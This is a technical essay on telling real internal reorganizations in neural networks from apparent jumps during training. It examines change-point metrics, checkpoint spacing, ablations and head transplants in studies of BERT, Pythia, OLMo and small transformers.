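It is tempting to say that the two-weight network reorganizes when u shoots up. Its behaviour changes fast, with the loss falling from 0.37 to 0.005 between t = 6 and t = 8. The weights change fast as well. At its quickest, each one moves nearly 400 times as fast as at the start, so even someone who ignored the outputs and looked only at the weights would see a burst. And the smaller the starting weights, the smaller the share of training the rise takes, which resembles the sharpening that physicists look for in a phase transition. (It isn't quite the same, because what changes here is the starting point and not the size of the network.)

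The case against calling the jump a reorganization is that the same process is at work at t = 1 and t = 6.9. One equation governs the whole run. The two weights move in the same direction throughout, along the line a = b, and ln u grows at a nearly constant rate for the entire plateau. Removing either weight sets the output to zero before, during and after the jump. Someone who knew to measure u could extend a straight line through ln u at t = 1 and t = 2 and predict a halfway point of about 6.6, close to the true 6.9.

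Most of this disagreement goes away once both sides say which sense of "reorganization" they mean. The same mechanism produces the output throughout, so there is no change of kind. Whether the mechanism's strength changed abruptly depends on the quantity used to express it. The change was abrupt in u but not in ln u, and neither is the true measure. The output is proportional to u, so u is the natural choice for describing what the network can do now. During the plateau, training multiplies u by a fixed factor per unit of time, so ln u is the natural choice for predicting what the network will do next.

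But the question is meaningless if any coordinate is allowed, because any quantity that only rises can be made to rise in a straight line by stretching its axis in the right places. Steady growth in a coordinate is evidence of gradual progress only if the coordinate also works on runs that weren't used to choose it. For the two-weight network, ln u passes this test because it grows steadily from any small, balanced start. It fails for the four-weight product, where it speeds up during the plateau. The quantity that changes steadily there is 1/a², which falls from 100 at a rate of about 2 per unit of time. In a real network, nobody knows the equation in advance, so a smooth coordinate found after the jump needs to be checked on new runs.

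The same conclusion applies to the softmax example as to u, because one head attends to the same token throughout and only its margin grows. In the verb example, however, removing the nearest-noun mechanism early in training switches the model's answer from "is" to "are", while removing it late changes nothing. This shows that the mechanism behind the answer changed in kind, although neither mechanism changed abruptly.

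When a change appears to happen depends on the quantity measured. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, attached a probe to a network learning modular arithmetic, the usual setting for grokking. The probe tries to sort the network's internal states into clusters, and Yang calculated when the solution with all the cluster centres in one place becomes unstable. That happened within about 40 steps, but accuracy on unseen examples did not change until more than 8,000 steps later. In Yang's theory, the separation between clusters at first grows exponentially from the level of noise, so it stays too small to detect for a long time.

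The instability is in the probe, and it means only that the internal states had spread out enough for clusters to be worth forming. It would be a stretch to say that the network had reorganized by step 40. The visible change never occurred in three runs without weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

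## Do several continuous measurements jump together?

When a change seems to happen depends on the metric, so researchers often track several continuous metrics at once. For each one, they estimate a change point, the training step where its curve bends most sharply. They then test whether the change points are closer together than chance and checkpoint spacing would produce.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, find the change point with a simple formula. For a metric f and a chosen distance Δ, the break is the step t that maximizes

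[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This formula is the change over the next Δ steps minus the change over the last Δ steps. Suppose a score is 30 at step 15,000, 32 at step 20,000, 50 at step 25,000 and 52 at step 30,000, and Δ is 5,000. The formula gives 18 − 2 = 16 at step 20,000 and 2 − 18 = −16 at step 25,000. The break is where the value is highest, at step 20,000, when the climb begins. For a quantity that falls, such as the loss, the highest value comes at the end of the fall, so a researcher who wants the beginning has to reverse the sign.

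The break also depends on how long the climb takes. An S-shaped logistic curve accelerates most when it has covered about 21% of its height. If two metrics both reach their midpoint at step 25,000, but one takes 2,000 steps to go from 10% to 90% and the other takes 10,000, their breaks are at about steps 24,400 and 22,000. The slower metric seems to change first, so midpoints are worth reporting as well as breaks.

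A bigger problem is that the formula always finds a change, even in a noisy straight line. Standard change-point methods avoid this. PELT, for example, splits a series into segments that differ in some property, such as their average, and adds a penalty for each split, so it can also return no splits.

The probability that two unrelated metrics jump together by chance depends on how many gaps between checkpoints the jumps could fall in. With 19 checkpoints there are 18 gaps. If each metric jumps in one gap, and all gaps are equally likely, they will jump in the same gap one time in 18. But fast changes tend to cluster early in training. If both metrics were equally likely to jump in any of the same four gaps, and never jumped elsewhere, they would jump together one time in four.

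### When two measurements count as independent

Suppose a network contains a quantity z, such as the strength of one mechanism, that grows from 0 to 1 over 10,000 training steps. Researchers don't measure z directly, but they have three metrics that rise steeply as z passes 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. The table shows when each metric jumps.

| Course of z | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
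|---|---|---|---|
| Steady ramp over all 10,000 steps | 3,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Jump from 0 to 1 between steps 5,000 and 5,100 | 5,030 | 5,050 | 5,070 |
| Ramp to 0.4 by step 5,000, jump to 0.6 by step 5,100, then ramp to 1 | 3,750 | 5,050 | 6,325 |

The test works well on the first two rows. The ramp spreads the three changes over 4,000 steps and the jump packs them into 40. (The order and the relative spacing are the same in both, so plotting the metrics against each other, with no step axis, would give the same picture for the ramp as for the jump.)

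This test works less well on the third row, where z jumps but only one metric has its threshold in the range z skips, so the change points don't agree. Disagreement between metrics is therefore weak evidence that nothing jumped.

If the thresholds are instead 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 and z rises steadily, the metrics jump at steps 4,800, 5,000 and 5,200. This looks like a joint transition even though z never sped up. Twenty more metrics with thresholds near 0.5 would make the agreement look stronger without adding evidence of a transition.

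Thresholds can easily coincide when the metrics are near-copies of one another, even if their formulas differ, because two formulas applied to the same outputs can still be forced to move together. For their agreement to be informative, the metrics must have been able to change separately. They need not be fully independent statistically, since metrics that respond to the same reorganization should be correlated. The best evidence that they can change separately is another run or network in which one changed without the other. It also helps to include a metric that has no threshold and rises roughly in proportion to z, because its curve shows whether z rose gradually or jumped.

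Researchers also need to choose the metrics before they know which ones jump. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026), the study mentioned earlier that counted "phase transitions" in image classifiers, did not do this. It tracked three properties in preliminary work and kept the one most sensitive to reorganization events. It then counted a transition whenever that property changed by more than 5% of its starting value between measurements five epochs apart. A run of 50 epochs has only about ten such intervals, and the largest network averaged 8.7 transitions on one dataset. If nearly every interval contains a transition, a jump in any other metric will almost always coincide with one.

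Finally, a change outside the network, such as a sudden change in the learning rate or the training data, can make every metric jump at the same step, however independent the metrics are.

### Syntax acquisition in BERT

Chen and colleagues have made the most thorough use of the test so far. They trained three copies of BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books, each with a different random seed. BERT is a transformer that learns by predicting hidden tokens, 15% of those in a text, from the words on both sides. In all three copies, the loss fell steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000.

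They compared the loss with a measurement of the model's attention and a test of its grammar. The attention measurement relies on grammatical relations between words, such as an adjective's dependence on its noun. For each attention head, they guessed that a word's partner is the word with which it exchanges the most attention. They then picked the best head for each type of relation and calculated how often its guesses were right. A high score means that the model has heads that specialize in particular grammatical relations.

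The grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence.

The attention score jumped first, as the loss began its steep fall, and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and then the grammar score jumped. Scores on most of a separate set of language-understanding tasks, for which the model gets some extra training, jumped at the same time as the attention score.

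Chen and colleagues also measured the complexity of the model's representations by estimating how many independent directions they vary in. This number fell for most of training, including just before the attention break, but rose between the attention break and the grammar break.

Both scores count right and wrong answers, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous versions. For attention, they used the weight on the correct partner instead of asking whether it was the largest. For grammar, they used p/(p + p′), where p and p′ are the probabilities of the acceptable and the unacceptable sentence. Both breaks remained, as they did when the step count was replaced with other measures of training progress, such as the distance the weights had moved. The learning rate had finished its warm-up by step 10,000 and was declining steadily, so no sudden change in the schedule explains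 the drop.

These checks are useful but incomplete. The ratio p/(p + p′) equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two sentences. This is a softmax over two options, and the attention weights are also softmax outputs, so a steady rise in m or in the raw attention scores could look steeper than it was. Averaging over 67,000 sentence pairs should reduce this effect in the grammar measurement, because m would cross zero at different times for different pairs. The softmax is a less likely explanation for the steep fall in the loss, since the loss is the negative log-probability itself. The model's outputs probably did change quickly, but it is still unclear whether the raw attention scores did.

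### What the order of events adds

The attention score jumped before the grammar score, so the jump in grammar cannot have caused the jump in attention. The jump in attention may have caused the jump in grammar, or both may have followed from something else. The order also counts against a sudden outside disturbance, which would probably have moved both scores at once, and against the two scores measuring the same thing.

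But a steady ramp with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7 also produces a staggered order, as do two unrelated changes that happen at different times. Three seeds are weak evidence against chance, since two unrelated events would occur in a given order in all three runs one time in eight. Testing whether grammar depends on the attention structure requires changing that structure and measuring the effect on grammar.

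Chen and colleagues did this by adding a term to the training loss. For every pair of grammatically linked words, the term multiplies the largest attention weight any head places between them by a constant. A positive constant penalizes this attention, and a negative one rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were as follows.

| Training | Loss on hidden words | Language-understanding score | Grammar score (guessing gives 0.50) |
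|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention penalized | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

With the penalty, neither the attention score nor the grammar score showed a clear break, as we would expect if the attention structure supports grammar.

The last row of the table is good evidence that the penalty doesn't lower the grammar score just by making the model worse at everything. Rewarding syntactic attention raised the loss far more than penalizing it did, yet the grammar score stayed at 0.74.

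The experiment supports the claim that the sudden jump in grammar depends on the attention structure, or on something closely tied to it that the penalty also suppressed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, which seems too strong. The ordinary model beat guessing by 0.24, and the penalized model scored 0.07 lower, losing less than a third of that advantage. The standard errors of the two scores are 0.02 and 0.03. Chen and colleagues also write that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

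The researchers also changed when the attention break happened by applying the penalty for only part of training, and the grammar break still came after it. This is better evidence that the two breaks are connected than three ordinary runs are, because unrelated breaks might not have stayed in order when one of them moved.

Across 25 finished BERT models that differ only in their seed, the attention score does not correlate with the grammar score or with the loss. This doesn't rule out a link between attention and grammar, because all 25 models had been through the transition, and grammar may need only a certain amount of syntactic attention. In the models that Chen and colleagues rewarded for syntactic attention, the grammar break came before the attention score had levelled off, which again suggests that a certain level is enough. If so, a threshold inside the model links the two scores.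 The lack of correlation is also useful for the test, because it shows that one score can vary without the other.

Chen and colleagues have a strong case that the outputs changed quickly and that a structure inside the network helped cause this. Their case for a change of kind is weaker because they did not identify the mechanism the model used for grammar before the transition, so it is hard to say what the new attention structure replaced.

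### Many metrics from one text

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) also reports that several continuous metrics jump together, but these metrics are far from independent. Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict the next character in a small collection of Shakespeare's writing, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters with the model, split the text into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text.

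From these words they calculated the number of distinct correct and incorrect words, the average length of the correct ones, and two statistics that compare the word counts with chance. For these statistics, they cut the text into 21-word windows and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. If words of one type turned up rarely and at random, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The index of dispersion is the variance divided by the mean, so it is 1 for a Poisson distribution and lower if the counts are more regular. The other statistic, the KL divergence, measures how far the whole distribution of counts is from a Poisson distribution.

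Hong and Hong found that the metrics changed together around epochs 230 to 250. The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The dispersion of correct words fell from near 1 to well below 1, while the dispersion of incorrect words rose. They regard the agreement of "multiple independent, continuous metrics" as evidence of a genuine reorganization.

All of these metrics come from the same generated text, though, and some are linked by arithmetic. Every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts add up to 21 and have the same variance. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q), so its dispersion is 1 − q, and the dispersion of the incorrect words is q. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the dispersion of correct words falls from 0.9 to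 0.1 and that of incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The KL divergence grows for correct words and shrinks for incorrect ones, as Hong and Hong also found. The apparent swap between the two types of word would therefore occur in any model that gradually gets more words right.

This simple model does not explain everything. Hong and Hong report that the dispersion of correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the transition while their KL divergence peaked. A temporary drop in q would explain the change in dispersion, but it would also lower the KL divergence.

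The way Hong and Hong generated text adds a threshold of its own. By default, they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next character. Suppose that after the letters "yo", the probability of "u" rises from 49% to 51% while the probability of a space falls from 51% to 49%. The output then switches completely from "yo" to "you". This resembles one of their main examples, in which "you" rises sharply as "y" and "yo" decline. Each generated character also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single switch can alter everything that follows. The metrics can therefore jump when the network changes only slightly, even though they are continuous functions of the text.

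The training and validation losses, which do not depend on decoding, showed no break. This is what one would expect if greedy decoding produced the jump, but it does not prove that the model improved gradually, because an average loss can hide sudden changes.

The timing of the changes doesn't even match closely across the metrics. Hong and Hong place the sharpest changes in the two statistics at epochs 230 to 250, but they also say the word frequencies at step 350 match those changes precisely and describe step 300 as still approaching the transition.

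They acknowledge that the link between their metrics and the model's internal representations "remains open", and that another decoding method might shift the transition. They give these caveats too little weight when they conclude that the results are genuine internal reorganizations. The study gives good evidence that the generated text changed quickly, but almost none about what happened inside the network.

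### Agreement created by coarse checkpoints

Even independent metrics will seem to jump together if too few checkpoints separate their jumps. Chen and colleagues measured how well BERT predicts a hidden word from contexts of different lengths. In ordinary training, it improved at every length at once. When they penalized syntactic attention, it improved at long contexts first and then at shorter and shorter ones. This difference could be real, but the ordinary model jumped later in the run, where they had saved fewer checkpoints, and they point out that this alone might explain why its improvements looked simultaneous.

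Studies of Pythia, a family of open language models, face the same difficulty. Pythia's developers released checkpoints at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. They released none between steps 256 and 512.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found a transition in this gap. They ran 96 documents through Pythia-1.4B and described each document's representation at each layer with two numbers. The first measures how far the document's tokens lie, on average, from the tokens of other documents, relative to their own spread, and the second measures how many directions they spread in. These two numbers trace a path as a document passes through the layers, and in finished models the paths end up in one small region.

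Almost none of the later-layer states were in this region at step 256, but the vast majority were at step 512. Between those steps, a coefficient that measures how much the movement at one layer carries over into the next fell to nearly zero. The rate at which neighbouring paths converge became positive without a jump, but Song and colleagues estimated it by pooling several checkpoints, which would blur any jump.

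The change was fast compared with the whole run, since the gap is less than 0.2% of it. The evidence that two things changed together is weaker. Two changes 200 steps apart would look simultaneous, and 200 steps is a long time for a model that has trained for only 256. The measurements are also not very independent. Song and colleagues could reproduce the drop in the carry-over coefficient by averaging its values before and after the transition, weighted by the share of states in the region. That fits their picture of a model moving from one phase to another, but it also means that the second measurement adds little to the first. The share itself has a threshold at the edge of the region, so states that drift steadily across the edge can produce a jump.

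In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information from each layer of a smaller model, Pythia-410M, fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy across the layers, and used the curve's steepness as the metric. PELT found a change point at step 256, with the average steepness rising from about 40 to 66.

This seems to confirm the result for Pythia-1.4B, but Rahbar also studied that model, and PELT found no change point in it. Its steepness was nearly 300 between steps 256 and 1,000 and nearly zero at step 4,000. Averages of steepness are also unreliable, because 23% of the fits in Rahbar's main comparison of finished models hit the maximum value of 300. This happens when the curve is so abrupt or noisy that no finite steepness fits best.

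The change point near step 256 may result from the choice of checkpoints. Rahbar used 19 checkpoints, and step 256 is the tenth, the middle one. If a metric rises by the same amount from each checkpoint to the next, the best split between low and high values is in the middle of the series. So a slow drift on a logarithmic axis could produce a change point near step 256 without any transition. Repeating the analysis with different checkpoints would be an easy way to check this.

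When the checkpoints do separate two events, the result can be informative. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads and attention sinks in three language models, each with about a billion active weights. Attention sinks are heads that put a large share of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Researchers sometimes treat both kinds of head as parts of a single early transition in attention. The table shows how many billions of tokens each model had been trained on at the first checkpoint to reach each milestone.

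| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 30 heads that attend to the current token | 6 | 52 | 20 |
| 30 heads that attend to the previous token | 6 | 117 | 20 |
| 10% of heads are attention sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50% of heads are attention sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

In Pythia, the first four milestones all fall on the same checkpoint. The previous checkpoint was at about 1 billion tokens, and the token count grew nearly sixfold between the two, so the four events could have happened at different times within that gap. In OLMo, the same four events fall on four different checkpoints. Xu therefore attributes the agreement in Pythia to the wide spacing of its checkpoints and doesn't treat it as evidence of a joint transition.

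Xu reports that attention sinks took 10 to 20 times as many tokens to form as induction heads did in OLMo and OLMoE. The ratio is uncertain because Xu used only about ten checkpoints per model. In OLMo, the induction heads reached their milestone between 10 and 23 billion tokens and the sinks reached 50% between 117 and 264 billion, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 26. In OLMoE, the induction heads had already formed by the first published checkpoint, so the ratio is at least 5 and has no upper limit. Each model's result also comes from a single training run. Still, a gap of at least fivefold in both models is enough to reject the idea that the heads and sinks formed in one event.

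The ratio also depends on which milestone counts as the formation of the sinks. In OLMoE, 10% of the heads were sinks by 41 billion tokens, one checkpoint after the induction heads appeared, but the share did not reach 70% until 1,677 billion. The sinks may have started to form at about the same time as the induction heads and then taken far longer to finish.

Xu also describes the growth of attention sinks as a sharp phase transition in OLMo and a gradual ramp in OLMoE, but OLMoE's early rise was about as fast per token as OLMo's. In OLMo, the sinks' share rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, an average of 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens. In OLMoE, it rose from 3.5% to 42% between 20 and 104 billion tokens, an average of 0.46 points per billion. OLMo's sinks may have formed in a burst between the two checkpoints, but only additional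 checkpoints from that interval could show this.

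## Removing and transplanting mechanisms before and after the change

Comparing measurements can show that several things in a network changed at about the same time. To find out which parts produce the behaviour, and whether they existed before the jump, researchers have to remove parts and move them between checkpoints. The procedure has four steps.

1. Find a candidate mechanism in a checkpoint after the transition, for example by removing attention heads one at a time and picking the head whose removal does the most damage.
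2. Ablate the same mechanism at every checkpoint and measure the damage. (Restricted and excluded loss, two measures from research on grokking, track ablations of this kind through training.)
3. Transplant the mechanism from a late checkpoint into an early one, and from the early one into the late one.
4. Amplify the early version by multiplying its output by a constant.

A transplant can use activations or weights. To transplant activations, researchers run the late network on a prompt, copy the output of one part, and insert it into the early network's run on the same prompt. To transplant weights, they copy the part's weights into the early network, which then computes the part's output from its own inputs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, point out that a part can look important in activations only because it passes on a signal that earlier parts computed. Copying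 the part's activations also transfers the result of that earlier computation, while copying its weights does not. So if the late activations help the early network and the late weights don't, the change probably happened in an earlier part.

The usual score for a transplant into the early network is the share of the gap it closes:

(hybrid − early) / (late − early).

### An invented example

Suppose a network answers 5% of questions correctly before a transition and 90% after it. Removing a part M after the transition cuts accuracy to 8%, but removing M before the transition changes nothing. M may have been absent then, present but weak, or present but masked, so these results don't show that it formed during the transition.

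Removing a mechanism M before the change can't show whether M is absent or present but weak, because accuracy is already near its lowest point and can barely fall further. Suppose that without M, the right answer scores 8 points below its strongest rival on a typical question. If M adds 12 points late in training, the right answer scores 4 points above the rival. If M adds only 2 points early in training, the right answer trails by 6 points with M and by 8 without it, so the network is wrong either way. A continuous metric, such as the gap between the two scores, would detect that 2-point difference.

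M could also have been masked early on. Another part of the network might have taken away 10 points while M added its full 12, or the later layers might not have been using M's output yet, in which case even a continuous metric would show no effect of removing it.

| Experiment | M was absent | M was weak | M was masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply M's output by six in the early network | Stays near 5% | Rises to about 90% | Rises if another part was outweighing M; stays near 5% if later layers ignored it |
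| Put the late M into the early network | Rises to about 90% | Rises to about 90% | Stays near 5% |
| Put the early M into the late network | Falls to about 8% | Falls to about 8%, but recovers if amplified | Stays near 90% |
| Remove the part that outweighs M, or give the early network the late versions of the layers that read M | Stays near 5% | Stays near 5% | Rises to about 90% |

Amplification distinguishes an absent M from a weak one, and transplanting the early M into the late network shows whether it was masked. Transplanting the late M into the early network is less reliable because, if it has no effect, M may have been masked or may depend on other parts that the early network lacks.

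The difference between a weak M and an absent one is also a matter of degree. It seems odd to call the early M present if it has to be multiplied by 1,000 before it helps.

### A head that learned to suppress a name

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, carried out nearly the whole procedure on Pythia models. Their prompts were unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of them, such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated name.

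Early in training, the models get worse at this task. The 160-million-parameter model starts near chance, drops to 32% accuracy at step 2,000, and then climbs to near-perfect accuracy. Its average loss on ordinary text falls throughout.

Dahiya and Blondin looked for the attention head that contributed most to the correct preference at the end of training. In the finished 160M model, this head puts 93% of its attention on the second "John" and lowers that name's score. At step 2,000, it puts less than 1% there, and its direct effect on the name's score is about 180 times smaller. They then copied the finished head's weights into the model at its low point.

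| Model | Logit difference at the low point | With the finished head's weights | At the end of training | Share of the gap closed | Share closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% | −5% |
| 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% | 11% |
| 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% | 6% |

The new head raised accuracy at the low point to between 69% and 89%, while scaling up the early head's output left accuracy below chance. So the suppressing head was closer to absent than to weak. It was not yet attending to the repeated name, and a larger output could not fix that.

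Dahiya and Blondin also found some masking. They identified a set of heads that copy the repeated name, and replacing these heads' outputs at the low point with an average from other prompts improved the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model and by 0.29 and 0.38 in the two larger ones. The models therefore failed early on partly because they copied the wrong name and partly because they could not yet suppress it.

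The best evidence for a change of kind comes from another experiment on the 160M model. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the network's internal state at the second "John" with the state from a sentence that had a different name there. This raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.20 at the low point, but lowered it from 3.79 to −0.33 at the end of training. Information that first hurt the network's performance had become essential to it, and a mechanism that only grew stronger would not reverse its effect in this way.

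Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects as the states from the other sentence. The effects came from wiping out the original state, regardless of what replaced it. Without this control, a reader could easily have credited the result to the inserted name.

The evidence about speed is weaker. In the 160M model, the head's attention to the repeated name rose from 1% to 85% between steps 2,000 and 3,000, which is less than 1% of the run. But its direct effect on the name's score grew more slowly, reaching only about a fifth of its final size at step 3,000 and about three-quarters at step 5,000.

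### Hybrids can produce effects of their own

Transplanting a head from a late checkpoint into an early one creates a network that training never produced. This network may enter internal states that neither checkpoint would reach, and *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) warns that a transplant can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use. A change in the output is therefore not enough to show that the transplanted head performed its usual function.

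Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted random heads as a control. The control moved eight heads and the main experiment moved only one, which favoured the null result. They also transplanted activations, comparing the suppressing head with an unrelated head with output of about the same size. In the 160M model, transplanting the suppressing head's activations raised the logit difference by 0.58, compared with 0.01 for the unrelated head.

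*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds a control in which the donor prompt follows the same rule as the original donor prompt but contains different tokens. If the transplant still helps, the benefit can't depend on the particular tokens.

One random control may be too few. The finished models that Xu studied got about 4% to 5% of the answers right on an artificial induction test, and a single random choice of control heads could change accuracy by several percentage points. Xu therefore compared each ablation with four to eight random choices. If results in the invented example vary as much, the difference between 5% and 8% could easily be noise.

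### Other parts can compensate for an ablation

Removing the suppressing head from the finished 160M model cut the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, but the model still chose the right name 78% of the time. Other heads contribute to the task, and some may do more when the suppressing head is removed.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this kind of compensation in large language models. When researchers ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

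*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that what looks like repair after researchers remove a head is partly due to other heads that already counteract it in the intact network. When the head is removed, their counteracting effect weakens too.

The damage from ablating a head can change during training even if the head doesn't. Suppose a head always contributes 0.5. Removing it does 0.5 of damage before a counterweight or a backup forms, and 0.2 afterwards. A plot of ablation damage across checkpoints would make the head appear to fade by 60%, although its contribution stayed the same. Researchers can catch this by plotting the head's direct contribution next to the damage, and by ablating the suspected backups together with the head.

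Compensation also means that a successful transplant doesn't prove the transplanted part is needed. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), restoring some signals in a network's second attention layer recovered a copying behaviour, but removing that layer's attention left the behaviour largely intact.

### Heads that swap roles

Tracing one head through training can make it look as if the network has reorganized when a job has only moved to another head. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the circuits behind four simple tasks, including the one with Mary and John, at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much every connection mattered and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the network's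 performance.

In the 160M model, one head began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens (roughly step 2,000) and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion (roughly step 14,000). Another head specialized in successors, such as Friday after Thursday. It lost this role towards the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable.

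Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. In the finished model, some heads detect that a name occurs twice. A second group passes this information to the heads that copy the correct name, while other heads lower the score of the repeated name. For each link in this chain, Tigges and colleagues divided the damage from cutting it by the damage from cutting everything that could feed the same heads. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write to the output. It did not shift dramatically when heads swapped roles.

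Someone who ablated only the name-copying head would conclude that the mechanism changed at 30 billion tokens, but the algorithm, which is a coarser description of the mechanism, stayed the same.

These results cover only the period after the circuit had formed, because Tigges and colleagues started scoring the algorithm once every type of head was in place. They say that circuits found at early checkpoints, where the model does the task badly, are "generally not meaningful". Stability after the transition is therefore not evidence against a reorganization during it. Dahiya and Blondin's experiments fill part of this gap for the same model. Together, the two studies suggest that the 160M model's way of choosing a name changed qualitatively between about steps 2,000 and 3,000, and that later changes mostly moved roles from one head to another.

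### Choosing the mechanism with hindsight

The procedure is biased because it starts from a late checkpoint. The head whose removal does the most damage is picked from 144 candidates, so its lead over the others is probably partly due to chance. Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge this problem for the size of the ablation effect in the finished model, and rely on the transplants as separate evidence. They tested the copying heads more strictly, choosing them on one set of prompts and measuring their effect on prompts with other names and sentence patterns.

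Fresh prompts don't remove the other bias, which is that a head chosen because it matters late will tend to matter less early. This happens even in a network that performs the task equally well throughout but shifts it from some heads to others. A search of the finished model would miss the head that copied names until 30 billion tokens. If a researcher instead chose heads at 10 billion tokens and traced them forward, the same network would seem to be losing its mechanism.

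The remedy is to search for mechanisms both before and after the change. Dahiya and Blondin found the copying heads by searching at the low point, and a search of the finished model alone could have missed them. If the early network can't do the task at all, a checkpoint soon after the transition may be the best compromise. Xu reports that a checkpoint between 0.3% and 2% of the way through training was enough to identify about two-thirds of the circuit in each of the three models studied.

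### Attention patterns and the learning of facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used transplants to study a plateau in training. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other facts in sentences whose wording varied. The model quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the level achievable from these frequencies alone, before the model began to learn who was born where.

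They suspected that the model was learning which words to attend to. To recall a person's birthplace, it has to attend to the person's name, and until it does, the training signal doesn't reach the name properly.

To test this, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints from one training run and then restarted training from the same initial weights. For each text, the new model used the attention weights that one of the saved checkpoints computed on that text. The rest of the new model trained normally.

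The new model learned faster when its attention came from a later checkpoint, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints saved during the plateau. With attention from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau at all. However, attention from steps 500 and 1,000 was worse than attention from the untrained model. At that stage, the original model had learned to attend more to the words that reveal the type of fact, such as "was born in", and less to the name.

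This is good evidence that something useful was forming while the loss was flat. Attention from the middle of the plateau already helped, and leaked knowledge can't explain that, because the model had no knowledge of individuals during the plateau. Attention weights taken from a model that already knows the facts could leak some of its knowledge.

Unlike in an ordinary transplant, the recipient kept training, so the experiment measured how well the attention supported learning, not whether it gave the early network an ability at once. This resembles experiments that clamp activations during training to change when a transition occurs. The experiment can't establish that attention was the only thing holding the model back. The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, which suggests that the model also had to see several biographies of the same person before it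 could learn anything about them. Most of the experiments used a single random seed.

These results fit an internal threshold better than the other explanations for a sudden improvement. Attention to names grew throughout the plateau, and the loss fell once there was enough of this attention for the rest of the model to learn from.

### An ability that ordinary prompts don't reach

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) report a clear case of masking. They trained image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether the generators could produce small blue circles. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did.

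Park and colleagues then tried to strengthen the request, either by adding a "blue" component to the network's internal activations or by exaggerating the colour in the prompt. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

Adding "blue" cannot fully explain why the interventions work, because the same interventions failed before step 6,000. The network must have contributed something that it acquired around then. Park and colleagues conclude that the ability appeared suddenly and that ordinary prompts elicited it only later. Their evidence for suddenness is accuracy as judged by a classifier, so a threshold in the readout could account for some of the suddenness.

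They also transplanted the module that processes the prompt from the final checkpoint into earlier ones. If the early network had the ability but couldn't interpret the prompt, this should let it produce small blue circles. In some runs it did, from about the same step as with the other two methods, and in others it didn't. So the explanation seems right for some runs, and the rest may have needed changes elsewhere as well.

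### Checkpoints that use different internal coordinates

A transplant can fail because the two networks represent the same information differently. A head taken from after the change may signal that a noun is plural by moving the network's internal state in one direction, while the layers of the network from before the change detect plurals along another. The earlier network would then not use the signal, even though it is correct.

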